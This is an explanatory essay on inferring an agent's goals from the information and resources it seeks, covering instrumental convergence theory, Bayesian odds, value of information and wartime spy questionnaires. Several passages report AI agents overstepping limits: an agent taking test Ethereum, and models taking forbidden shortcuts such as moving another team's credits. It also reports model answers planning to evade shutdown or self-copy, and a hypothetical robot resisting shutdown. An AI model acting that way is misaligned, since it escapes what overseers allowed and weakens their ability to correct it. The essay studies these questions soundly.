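# What an Agent's Choice of Information and Resources Reveals About Its Goals

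## Why agents with different goals seek the same things

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do this to one another all the time, and AI researchers have built formal methods for it, mostly so that machines can learn what people want. People can also use these methods to work out what a machine wants. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on where it expects them to lead, including a person, a firm, or an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Almost any agent can use information and resources, whatever its goal, so an observer learns little from the fact that an agent gathers them, but the details of what it gathers and how can be more useful.

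Suppose one AI agent is trying to cure a disease and another is trying to make money in financial markets. Both start by renting a lot of computing power and reading widely. An observer can see what each agent rents and reads but doesn't know which agent is which. What could the observer learn by watching?

An agent's computing bill probably reveals very little about its goals, and what it reads reveals more, though perhaps less than one would expect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), imagined a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer and reads the entire biomedical literature within hours. A trader in drug-company shares would want much of the same literature, so that reading alone wouldn't show that the system's goal was to cure cancer.

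### The convergence thesis

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake (many philosophers write "final goal"). An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. The trading agent rents processors to train a forecasting model, wants the forecasts so that it can make profitable trades, and wants the trades for the money. If it wants money for no further reason, money is its terminal goal and everything earlier in the chain is instrumental. The immediate goal of an act is the nearest purpose that explains it, so the agent's immediate goal in renting processors is to train the model. An observer who works this out may still not know the agent's terminal goal, because disease researchers also train models.

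Some goals, such as acquiring money, computing power or knowledge, help achieve most terminal goals and are called convergent instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, he gave the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. It would still resist being switched off, since it can't play while it is off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

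Most later writers start from the version of this claim in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists resources among these things and expects agents to value many kinds of information as well. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after making them, to keep rechecking the count, provided it didn't have to sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with their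 other plans.

The second half of the thesis doesn't follow directly from the first. Thorstad treats them as separate claims, one about what would help an agent and one about what agents will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to secure it. An agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

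Thorstad and Gallow raise these objections against arguments that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, but the objections also help anyone trying to infer an agent's goals. If an agent weighs how useful something is against the drawbacks of getting it, and what counts as a drawback depends on its goals, then the drawbacks it accepts and the methods it is willing to use are both evidence about those goals.

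There is a tension at the bottom of all this. Convergence, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it, is a way of predicting behaviour from ignorance: somebody who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental ones. Goal inference runs in the opposite direction, from behaviour back to goals, and whatever makes the prediction easy makes the inference hard. If nearly every goal leads to buying computing power, the purchase can't single out one of them. (How far formal versions of the thesis hold up is a separate matter, and Tarsney himself thinks it may have limited predictive use.)

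*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates what an observer can infer. Someone who came upon a huge alien structure of pipes and high-voltage superconducting cables could reasonably guess that an intelligence built it for some purpose, because making almost anything efficiently involves moving materials from place to place. They couldn't tell whether the aliens were making cars or computers.

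Bostrom's version of the thesis does leave room for finding out more. What he thinks an observer can predict is that an agent will pursue the convergent things, and he says explicitly that this doesn't extend to the specific actions it will take. Nor is all knowledge useful to everyone. Which kinds help depends on the agent's final goals and on its situation, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may hardly need knowledge of its own. (The value of information, meaning how much an agent's expected payoff rises if it can learn something before it acts, makes that dependence exact.)

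### Odds, and acts that leave them alone

Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic. The odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. An observer starts with prior odds, sees the agent do something, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the act is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The result is the posterior odds. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives, the two hypotheses can be any two, so they can be two candidate goals from a longer list that the observer is trying to tell apart:

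posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an observer knows that trading agents are four times as common as cure-seeking ones, so the prior odds that an agent seeks a cure are 1 to 4. The agent rents computing power, which 90% of agents of either kind would do in their first week. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. The agent then downloads a database of protein structures, which 30% of cure-seeking agents and 2% of trading agents would do. The likelihood ratio for this download is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, so the odds rise to 15 to 4, or a probability of about 79% that the agent seeks a cure.

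How much an observer can learn from an act about which kind of agent did it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that each kind would do it. This is easy to forget when the act is dramatic. If one in a thousand agents of either kind would buy a whole data centre, an observer who sees an agent buy one may be astonished but learns nothing about which kind it is.

The ratio also depends on the candidate goals. Renting computing power doesn't help distinguish the cure from the markets, but if the candidates include the goal of Gallow's milk-fetching agent, the same rental is strong evidence against that goal. Convergence therefore makes an acquisition uninformative only among the many goals that it would serve equally well.

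### From a goal to a probability

An observer who had watched thousands of agents with known goals could estimate probabilities like 0.30 and 0.02 by counting how often they made each choice. Usually, though, the observer needs a model that takes a goal and returns the probability of each choice. The simplest such model assumes that the agent always takes its best option, but then one mistake would permanently rule out the agent's true goal.

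The standard alternative is the noisy-choice rule. Most papers call it Boltzmann rationality, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to work by Luce in 1959. Under this rule an agent picks better options more often than worse ones, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Written out, following Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, with slightly different symbols:

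P(c | g) = exp(β · V(c, g)) / Σ exp(β · V(x, g))

V(c, g) is how much option c is worth to an agent with goal g, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option x the agent could have taken. β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it approaches always taking the best option.

Suppose an agent must choose between two datasets at the same price, one of protein structures and one of stock-exchange orders. The protein data is worth 3 to a cure-seeking agent and the exchange data 1, and these values are reversed for a trader. With β = 1, the cure-seeking agent picks the protein data 88% of the time and the trader picks it 12% of the time, so seeing that choice multiplies the odds that the agent is seeking a cure by about 7.4. With β = 0, each picks it half the time, so the choice leaves the odds unchanged.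 With β = 2, it multiplies them by about 55.

An observer who assumes β = 2 when β is actually 1 will treat 7-to-1 evidence as 55-to-1 evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, both in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is especially harmful to inferences about what someone wants, and that estimating β from the behaviour helps to avoid this.

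The formula's probabilities don't depend on usefulness that every option shares, which matters for convergence. If we add 10 to all four values because any data is worth something to any agent, the factor exp(10β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the probabilities stay the same.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same effect in a small grid world with a rug. A person choosing between two routes for a robot, one over the rug and one around it, picks the one around it. The robot can infer that the person doesn't want it on the rug, but not whether the person wants it to reach the target square, because both routes end there. An observer therefore needs to know what the agent turned down as well as what it chose, and often has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

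The rule has known weaknesses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training language models from human feedback, points out that a fixed β treats every departure from what a person wants as uniform noise, when some departures are systematic bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the rule isn't the only plausible model of noisy choice, and argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models. Both works are about people, but the objection probably applies to AI agents too, since there is no obvious reason to expect them to err more randomly than people do.

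### The goal signal

An acquisition here means any act of obtaining information or a resource. Its likelihood ratio is the product of two factors: the ratio for acquiring something of that general kind, and the ratio for the particulars, given the kind. When the acquisition serves a convergent goal, the first factor is close to 1, so nearly all the evidence comes from the second. The goal signal is the evidence about goals that remains in the particulars after the observer sets aside what all the candidate goals share.

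At least six particulars can differ between goals. For the two agents they might look like this:

| What can differ | The agent seeking a cure | The agent trading on markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it seeks | Protein structures, trial results | Price histories, company accounts |
| How much | Enough computing for its simulations | As much computing as still adds to profit |
| In what order | Biology first, laboratory supplies later | Market data first, company research later |
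| At what price | Pays a lot for a rare cell line, little for speed | Pays a lot to see prices a moment sooner |
| By what means | Asks a hospital for patient records | Buys data from a broker |
| When it stops | When a treatment works | When the next trade no longer pays |

A case from October 2026 shows why it is hard to tell which level of goal this signal reveals in a real AI agent. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports that the agent took test Ethereum tokens to complete its task. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network, and its test tokens are for trying out software rather than for spending. A greedy agent would have had little use for them, so the choice counts against greed and fits the immediate goal of finishing the task. It leaves open what, if anything, the agent wanted beyond that.

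Controlled tests also support this. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as moving another team's credits to cover a budget shortfall. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents seem to have mostly taken what the task required, which is evidence about an immediate goal. The researchers caution that their label describes the type of act, not its cause, and that ambiguous instructions or learned associations could also produce such acts.

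Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, give a further reason for caution. They tested successive versions of one language model on the same 76 prompts and counted the answers that contained convergent reasoning, such as plans for the model to evade shutdown or copy itself. The share was 25.0% after the model had trained on example answers, and 38.2% after it had then trained on preferences between answers. During the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that followed, the share reached 46.1% early on and ended at 11.8%. The height of the peak is uncertain, since the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there. Still, anyone who infers terminal goals from such answers has to suppose that the model acquired a set of goals and then lost most of them within one training process. It seems more likely that the answers reflect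 something shallower, and Alparslan and colleagues also say that an answer of this kind doesn't establish a corresponding internal goal.

An agent may not even have a single terminal goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that the ends of AI systems come from outside, through design, training and deployment, and that different ends can apply at different levels of the same system, where they may align, conflict or partly overlap. If that's right, an observer could correctly identify an agent's immediate goal from what it buys and reads, but still not know which higher-level goal it serves. What the user asked for and what training rewarded, for example, could make the same choices equally probable, so the likelihood ratio between them would again be 1.

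## How a goal determines which information is worth having

Agents with different goals may look up different information, and decision theory explains exactly why. An agent choosing between options often doesn't know which is best. Its goal determines what counts as best, and therefore which facts could help it choose.

### What a fact is worth

The standard way of putting a price on information dates from the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the problem in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the usual reference for the idea. It belongs to decision analysis, the systematic study of how to choose under uncertainty, and Ponssard, in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, calls it one of that field's cornerstones. The value of information is the best payoff an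 agent can expect if it learns something before acting, minus the best payoff it can expect if it acts straight away:

VOI(S, g) = Σ P(s) · max E[U(a, g) | s] − max E[U(a, g)]

Here S is a source of information, such as a database or a weather forecast, and the sum runs over every result s the agent might get from it. U(a, g) is the payoff of action a to an agent with goal g, E is the average over whatever the agent still doesn't know, and "max" picks the action with the highest average. In the first term the agent can pick a different action for each result, while in the second it has to pick the same action for all of them.

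In *Infants' interpretation of information-seeking actions*, Varga, Csibra and Kovács give the example of someone deciding whether to pack an umbrella for a trip, for whom the forecast is valuable to the extent that it helps with that decision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of rain is 30%, and that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother to the traveller and getting soaked is 10. Without a forecast she should pack the umbrella, because leaving it behind would mean 3 units of bother on average. With a perfect forecast she would pack it only when rain was coming, which would reduce her average bother from 1 unit to 0.3, so the forecast is worth 0.7 units to her. For her companion, a soaking is only 0.5 units of bother. He would leave his umbrella at home even if he knew it was going to pour, so the same forecast is worth nothing to him.

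Information can also be worthless because it is too weak. A vaguer forecast might move the chance of rain either down to 20% or up to 40%. The traveller who hates getting wet learns something from it, but she would still lose at least 2 on average by leaving her umbrella behind, so she packs it either way. The formula gives zero whenever the same action is best after every possible result. The agent then takes that action with or without the information, and the action's payoff averaged over all the results is its ordinary expected payoff, so the two terms are equal.

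Most agents make a series of decisions rather than one. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) extends Howard's idea to that case by comparing two planners. One takes into account the observations it will make along the way, and the other plans as if its beliefs would never change. The value of information is the difference between what the two can expect to achieve.

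### One lookup and two candidate goals

Suppose two independent statements, A and B, are each true with probability one half. An agent with goal 1 gets a reward of 1 if its action matches A (for example, if it bets correctly on whether A is true) and 0 otherwise. An agent with goal 2 gets the same rewards for matching B. Without more information, both agents can only guess, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. Learning whether A is true raises the goal-1 agent's expected reward to 1, so that information is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to it. Learning whether B is true is worth 0 to it, because it would still have to guess about A. For the goal-2 agent, learning about B is worth 0.5 and learning about A is worth 0.

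If each agent gets one lookup and follows the noisy-choice rule with β = 4, the goal-1 agent looks up A about 88% of the time and the goal-2 agent about 12% of the time. An observer who sees an agent look up A should therefore multiply the odds that the agent has goal 1 by e², or about 7.4.

Few real facts are useful for one goal and useless for the other. The results of a drug trial matter both to an agent seeking a cure and to one trading in the drug company's shares. Suppose instead that A is worth 0.5 to goal 1 and 0.4 to goal 2, and that B is worth 0.4 to goal 1 and 0.5 to goal 2. Each agent now picks its preferred fact only about 60% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls to e^0.4, about 1.5. Both facts are still very useful to both agents, but an agent's choice is evidence of its goal only to the extent that the facts' values differ between the goals, and here each differs by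 only 0.1.

The information the agent passed over also matters. Suppose fact A is worth 0.5 under either goal, while fact B is worth 0.5 under goal 2 and nothing under goal 1. Looking up A is then weak evidence for goal 1, because an agent with goal 2 would have looked up B half the time.

| What the facts are worth | If the agent looks up A | If it looks up B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A matters only to goal 1, B only to goal 2 | 7.4 to 1 for goal 1 | 7.4 to 1 for goal 2 |
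| Both matter to both, 0.5 and 0.4 in opposite order | 1.5 to 1 for goal 1 | 1.5 to 1 for goal 2 |
| A matters equally to both, B only to goal 2 | 1.8 to 1 for goal 1 | 4.2 to 1 for goal 2 |

These ratios are for a single lookup, and an observer who sees many lookups can combine their ratios. They also assume that the agent doesn't already know the answer. If it did, the fact would be worth nothing to it, whatever its goal.

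### Free information, and sources that are better for everyone

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that looking at free information before acting never lowers an agent's expected payoff, and raises it if there is some chance that the information will lead the agent to a better choice. This is because the agent can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway.

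Good's theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, expects to go on doing so, and then takes the option with the highest expected payoff. The information must take no money, time or other resources to get, which is why Gallow's milk-fetching agent gains nothing by stopping to read. Getting the information must also leave the agent's options and payoffs unchanged. Other people's reactions can change them, as when someone who takes a genetic test before buying life insurance may have to disclose a bad result and pay more. Finally, the agent must care about outcomes rather than its own state of knowledge, unlike a reader who would rather not know how a detective novel ends.

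Where the assumptions hold, Good's theorem is something like a proof of the convergence thesis for information. No agent has a reason to refuse free information, so an observer learns little from seeing one accept it. The observer learns more when the information has a price. Suppose an agent can only look up A or act immediately. If the lookup is free, the goal-1 agent takes it 88% of the time. The goal-2 agent, which has no use for A but loses nothing by looking it up, takes it half the time, so the ratio is 1.8. At a price of 0.4, the goal-1 agent takes it 60% of the time and the goal-2 agent 17%, and the ratio rises to 3.6.

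Good compared looking with not looking, while the mathematician David Blackwell, in papers of 1951 and 1953, asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem. Source Y is a blurred version of source X if someone could reproduce Y's results by discarding parts of X's results or adding random errors to them. The abstract of a scientific paper, for example, is a blurred version of the full text. If Y is a blurred version of X, then X is at least as good as Y for every decision problem, since an agent with X could do the blurring itself. Blackwell also proved the converse, that Y must be a blurred version of X if X is at least as good as Y for every decision problem. So if neither source is a blurred version of the other, X is better for some decision problems and Y is better for others.

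Two sources can be unranked even when both are about the same fact, as with some medical tests. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease. One test detects every case but also comes back positive for half of the healthy patients. The other never gives a false positive but detects only half of the cases. A cautious doctor counts a missed case as a loss of 4 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, while a sparing doctor reverses these losses.

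With no test, the cautious doctor treats everybody. The test that never misses lets her safely send home anyone who tests negative, and by the formula it is worth 0.25 per patient. The test without false alarms is worth nothing to her, because a patient who tests negative still has a one-in-three chance of being sick, so she would treat that patient anyway. For the sparing doctor, only the test without false alarms has any value.

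| Test | Worth to the cautious doctor | Worth to the sparing doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never misses a case | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never gives a false alarm | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If all three tests cost the same and β is 4, both doctors choose the perfect test about 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an observer learns nothing from that choice about which doctor made it. The cautious doctor is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as the other doctor to choose the test that never misses.

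This pattern is general, with two qualifications. First, a source that is at least as good for every goal may be much better for one goal and only barely better for another. An imperfect chooser will pick it more reliably in the first case, so the choice is still slight evidence about the goal. The choice reveals nothing when the advantage is the same size for all the candidate goals, or when the agents never make mistakes and all gain something from the better source. Second, Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that *some* pair of decision problems will rank two unranked sources in opposite ways, and the candidate goals an observer is considering may not be such a pair. For example, patents and news reports are unranked, but if both candidate goals favour patents by the same margin, an agent's choice to read patents doesn't help the observer tell which goal it has.

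### Searching to decide and searching to learn

All of this assumes that the agent wants information to help it make a decision. Markant and Gureckis (2012), in *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, call this "interested" search, a term from Chater, Crocker and Pickering. In "disinterested" search, the agent just wants to reduce its uncertainty about the world. The usual measure of success is then information gain, the expected fall in entropy (uncertainty measured in bits). The perfect forecast has the same information gain for both travellers, about 0.88 bits, although only one of them has any use for it.

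Markant and Gureckis tested whether people search to save points or to gain information, using a game in which players had to find coloured shapes hidden in a grid. Players lost one point for every square they uncovered and two for every mistake when they later filled in the shapes. Someone playing only for points should care more about large shapes than small ones, because misjudging a large shape leads to more mistakes. Someone who only wants to know which arrangement is hidden should uncover the square that will rule out the most possibilities. In the first experiment, with six players and rectangular shapes, both strategies led to nearly the same choices. The second experiment used letter shapes for which the strategies differed, and the choices of 16 students fitted the information-seeking strategy better than the point-saving one.

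Markant and Gureckis conclude that people tend to value information over the gains and losses of the particular task. The sample was small, the stakes were points in a game, and their models look only one move ahead, so this isn't strong evidence about how people search when something important depends on it. But any disinterested search makes an agent's lookups weaker evidence of its goal. In the example with A and B, each fact removes one bit of uncertainty, so an agent that only wants to be less uncertain has no preference between them, whatever its goal. If half of an agent's lookups are made only to reduce uncertainty and the observer can't tell which half, looking up A favours goal 1 by about 2.2 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

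Some artificial agents search this way by design. In active inference, a framework from neuroscience also used in machine learning and robotics, an agent scores each plan by how much it prefers the likely outcomes plus how much information it expects to gain. Wei shows that the bonus for information can make up for a planner's failure to account for what it will learn later, bringing its behaviour closer to optimal. He also points out that the bonus may distract the agent from its task, in which case an observer who treated every lookup as a clue to that task would be misled.

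An agent that expects to face many decisions it can't yet foresee has a practical reason to learn widely. It would have that reason under most goals, so seeing it learn widely doesn't help an observer tell which of them it has.

People seem to assume from very early in life that other people's searches have a practical purpose. Varga and colleagues explain that a search is harder to interpret than a reach for a cup, because its intended effect is a change in the searcher's mind, which nobody else can see, and because one glance can answer many different questions. They suggest that observers look for a practical goal that the searcher is uncertain how to reach. In their experiment, 24 infants aged 14 months watched an animated ball that always went to a toy duck. The duck and another object then jumped into boxes, and the ball climbed a ladder from which it could see into them. The infants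 looked at the scene for 18.2 seconds on average if the ball had already seen which box the duck was in, and for 13.1 seconds if it hadn't. Longer looking usually indicates surprise, so the infants may have understood that the ball had no need to check. The researchers describe the result as compatible with their theory rather than proof of it. They found no significant difference in pupil size, and they excluded as many infants as they kept, mostly for crying or fussing.

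If both findings hold up, observers will probably read too much into the searches they see, because they tend to assume that a search serves a decision, while searchers often just want to know.

### The questions German handlers sent to their spies

During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, ran captured or willing German agents as double agents, who kept sending their German handlers messages that British officials had approved. The handlers sent back questions, and one of the system's seven aims was to learn the enemy's plans from those questions. J. C. Masterman, who took part in the work, wrote the official account in 1945, later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). His reasoning, which is close to the idea of the value of information, was that the Germans wouldn't ask many questions about the defences of south-east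 England if they meant to land in the south-west.

Masterman found the changes in the questions informative, though taken together the questions look like general learning. By the autumn of 1942 the handlers had asked about 354 factories and firms and, in roughly the same period, 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, most of the questions about airfields concerned fighter bases. In 1941, after the British began bombing the Continent, the handlers became more interested in bomber bases.

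Questions about food changed too. In the autumn of 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the handlers asked where Britain stored its food. By the following spring they were asking more about rations and whether people could buy the amounts on their ration cards, and in the summer they asked about shipments from the Americas. British officials inferred that Germany had given up on a quick victory and was relying on a blockade. In August 1941 they told the army command responsible for home defence that they expected no large offensive against Britain that year. They were right, though the command had already reached the same view from other evidence. That autumn the handlers asked about both stores and prices, which the officials found harder to interpret because an invading army would also need to find food. They decided, on the whole, that the questions meant a tighter blockade.

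Several things besides German plans affected the questions. Each German intelligence station had its own concerns. Hamburg usually wanted weather reports and air force information, while Brest was mostly interested in sabotage, so one station's questions alone revealed more about that station's job than about Germany's strategy. Some questions came from false beliefs. Between March and July 1942 the handlers tried at least five times to find out about a "crusher" tank that didn't exist. The British also influenced the questions. An agent pressed for details about troops in East Anglia could mention rumours of troop movements in Scotland and offer to go and look. The Germans seldom turned down the offer, and any questions they then asked about Scotland were partly the result of British prompting.

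Masterman thought the British could have made more use of the messages, and that careful study of all of them would have given an accurate picture of the more important German intentions throughout the war. This is a participant's judgment, and he doesn't count how often such readings turned out wrong. He also writes that although it was clear in retrospect that the questions gave a fairly accurate guide to German intentions, this was "not quite clear at the time".

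In the most famous case, the Germans sent Dušan Popov, a double agent whom the British called Tricycle, to the United States in August 1941 to set up a spy network. He carried a questionnaire of about three typed pages, a third of it about Hawaii. Most of the other questions were general, such as how many bombers the United States was building each month, but for Hawaii the Germans wanted the exact positions of named airfields, with sketches of hangars and fuel depots, and details of the dry docks at Pearl Harbor. The Allies missed the clue, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

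Masterman considered it a fair deduction that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war, and that plans for the attack were already far advanced in August. The FBI had the whole questionnaire. The British also had a copy, and Masterman regretted that they hadn't pressed its importance on the Americans. According to *Into the Lion's Mouth* (2018), a review in a journal published by the CIA, nobody warned the US military of this interest. The letters and replies in *Once More* (Bratzel and Rout, 1983) show that historians were still arguing about the affair, and about FBI director J. Edgar Hoover's part in it, more than forty years later.

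The deduction was probably less secure than Masterman made it sound. Pearl Harbor was the main base of the US Pacific Fleet, and a government that only wanted to know the fleet's strength would have asked many of the same questions. The questionnaire also came from Germany, so a reader had to guess that Japan might be the country with a use for the answers. The best evidence was the contrast between the questionnaire's broad questions about the rest of the country and its requests for sketches of particular buildings in Hawaii. A reader in August 1941 could have inferred from this an unusual interest in Hawaii, but not who would attack it or when.

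## When all goals rank two resources the same way, and when they do not

Agents acquire money, computing power and tools as well as facts. With any of these, every goal might favour the same choice, or the choice might depend on the goal. Blackwell's theorem distinguishes these cases for sources of information, and Tarsney gives a more general answer that covers anything that changes what an agent can bring about.

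### Positions and lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. As an invented example, suppose a city will fund a clinic, a bridge, a library or a park by drawing from a hat that holds one ticket for each. An agent with no resources has only one lottery available, in which each project has a 1/4 chance. An agent with money can buy two extra tickets for any one project, which raises that project's chance to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/6 each. It can also keep the money, or toss a coin to decide which project to back, so its position contains many lotteries.

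Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with what he calls a random agent. It has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent wants it. The agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility and chooses at random when options tie. The observer doesn't know the utility function and can only assign probabilities to what it might be. Tarsney puts three conditions on those probabilities: they stay the same if we swap the outcomes' labels, they don't rule out any region of possible utility functions, and they give zero probability to an agent that wants every outcome equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

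A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two positions, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for all probabilities that meet the three conditions.

### Money and vouchers

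One position gives an agent more power than another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that this ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent. For example, an agent that wants the clinic will take a voucher for two extra clinic tickets. An agent that only wants the bridge gains nothing from the voucher, but it loses nothing by taking it because it can throw it away.

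One position gives more power than another by *interiority* if an agent in it could choose any lottery the weaker position offers, and could also shift a little of that lottery's probability from any outcome to any other. Since every agent with a goal prefers some outcome to some other, every such agent can do better in the stronger position, and the ranking is absolutely convergent. Money meets this condition in the city's draw, because it can raise the chance of whichever project the agent prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work this way in general, though he admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

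The difference between the two rankings matters a great deal to an observer. Suppose one agent wants only the clinic and another wants only the bridge, and both follow Tarsney's rules:

| What the observer sees | Clinic agent does this | Bridge agent does this | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the money rather than nothing | Always | Always | 1 |
| Takes the voucher rather than nothing | Half the time or more: always, in fact | Half the time | 2 to 1 for the clinic |
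| Takes the voucher rather than the money | Half the time | Never | Rules out the bridge |

The clinic agent always takes a free voucher because the voucher helps it, while the bridge agent is indifferent and takes it half the time. If the agents acquire resources by the noisy-choice rule with β = 4 and then use them as well as they can, the three ratios become 1, about 1.5 and about 1.9. So taking the all-purpose resource, money, gives no evidence about the agent's goal here, and only spending it does. Taking a specialised resource gives some evidence, and choosing it over the all-purpose one gives the most.

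Other convergent goals fit the same pattern. A destroyed agent can get only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true but uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies to this kind of objection that his results also apply when gaining power requires giving something up. Any agent with a goal will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that is better by interiority.

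How much risk an agent will take to get the money depends on its goal. Suppose trying to get the money carries some chance that the agent's least favourite project wins outright. An agent that wants only the bridge has a 1/4 chance of getting it without the money and a 1/2 chance with it, so it would accept up to a 50% risk. An agent that would be equally happy with anything except the park has a 3/4 chance of success without the money and 5/6 with it, so it would accept at most a 10% risk. Both agents want the money, but an observer who sees an agent take a 30% risk to get it can rule out the second goal.

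### Removing one outcome or favouring another

Inclusion and interiority leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* positions can be convergent, even if it only has to be weakly convergent overall and strictly convergent where it puts one position above another.

His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, and the city's four projects are enough to follow it. Option 1 lets the agent remove one project's ticket from the hat, leaving the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it add two tickets for one project, as the money did. If an agent gets 1 when a project it likes wins and 0 otherwise, its expected utilities are:

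| The agent's goal | Option 1: remove a project | Option 2: favour a project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything but the park | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only the bridge | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If nearly every agent in a population dislikes exactly one project, and each project is equally likely to be the disliked one, a random agent from that population will almost certainly take option 1. If nearly every agent instead likes exactly one project, a random agent will almost certainly take option 2. Both populations can meet Tarsney's three conditions, so those conditions alone don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose. No single ranking of the options, including a tie, is correct for both populations.

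This makes the agent's choice harder to predict but more useful for inferring its goals. The choice helps show whether the agent is "easy to please", in Tarsney's phrase, and mainly wants protection from a few bad outcomes, or "hard to please" and mainly wants a better chance at a few good ones. With β = 4, choosing option 1 favours the hypothesis that the agent is easy to please by about 1.9 to 1. The choice doesn't show which project the agent dislikes, but the observer can learn that from which ticket the agent removes.

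A choice can also be strictly convergent and still reveal a lot. Suppose one position fixes the clinic's chance at 70% and the other projects' at 10% each. Another gives the bridge 70% and the others 10% each, but lets the agent move a few percentage points between any projects. If we swap the labels of the clinic and the bridge, the second position is better by interiority, and Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose it. This tendency towards power may be slight, though, because nearly all the agents that clearly prefer the clinic to the bridge will choose the first position. The observer therefore mostly learns which of the two projects the agent prefers.

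Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position under every utility function. An observer would therefore learn least about an agent's goal from seeing it take such an opportunity, just when the goal would matter most. Tarsney expects convergence to predict less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving other things up, so choices there should reveal more about an agent's goal.

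### Counting the goals that favour an option

The best-known theorems about power come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and its goal is the list of rewards. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

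V(s, R) is the total reward an agent with rewards R can expect if it starts in state s and acts optimally, and E is the average over the possible lists of rewards. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

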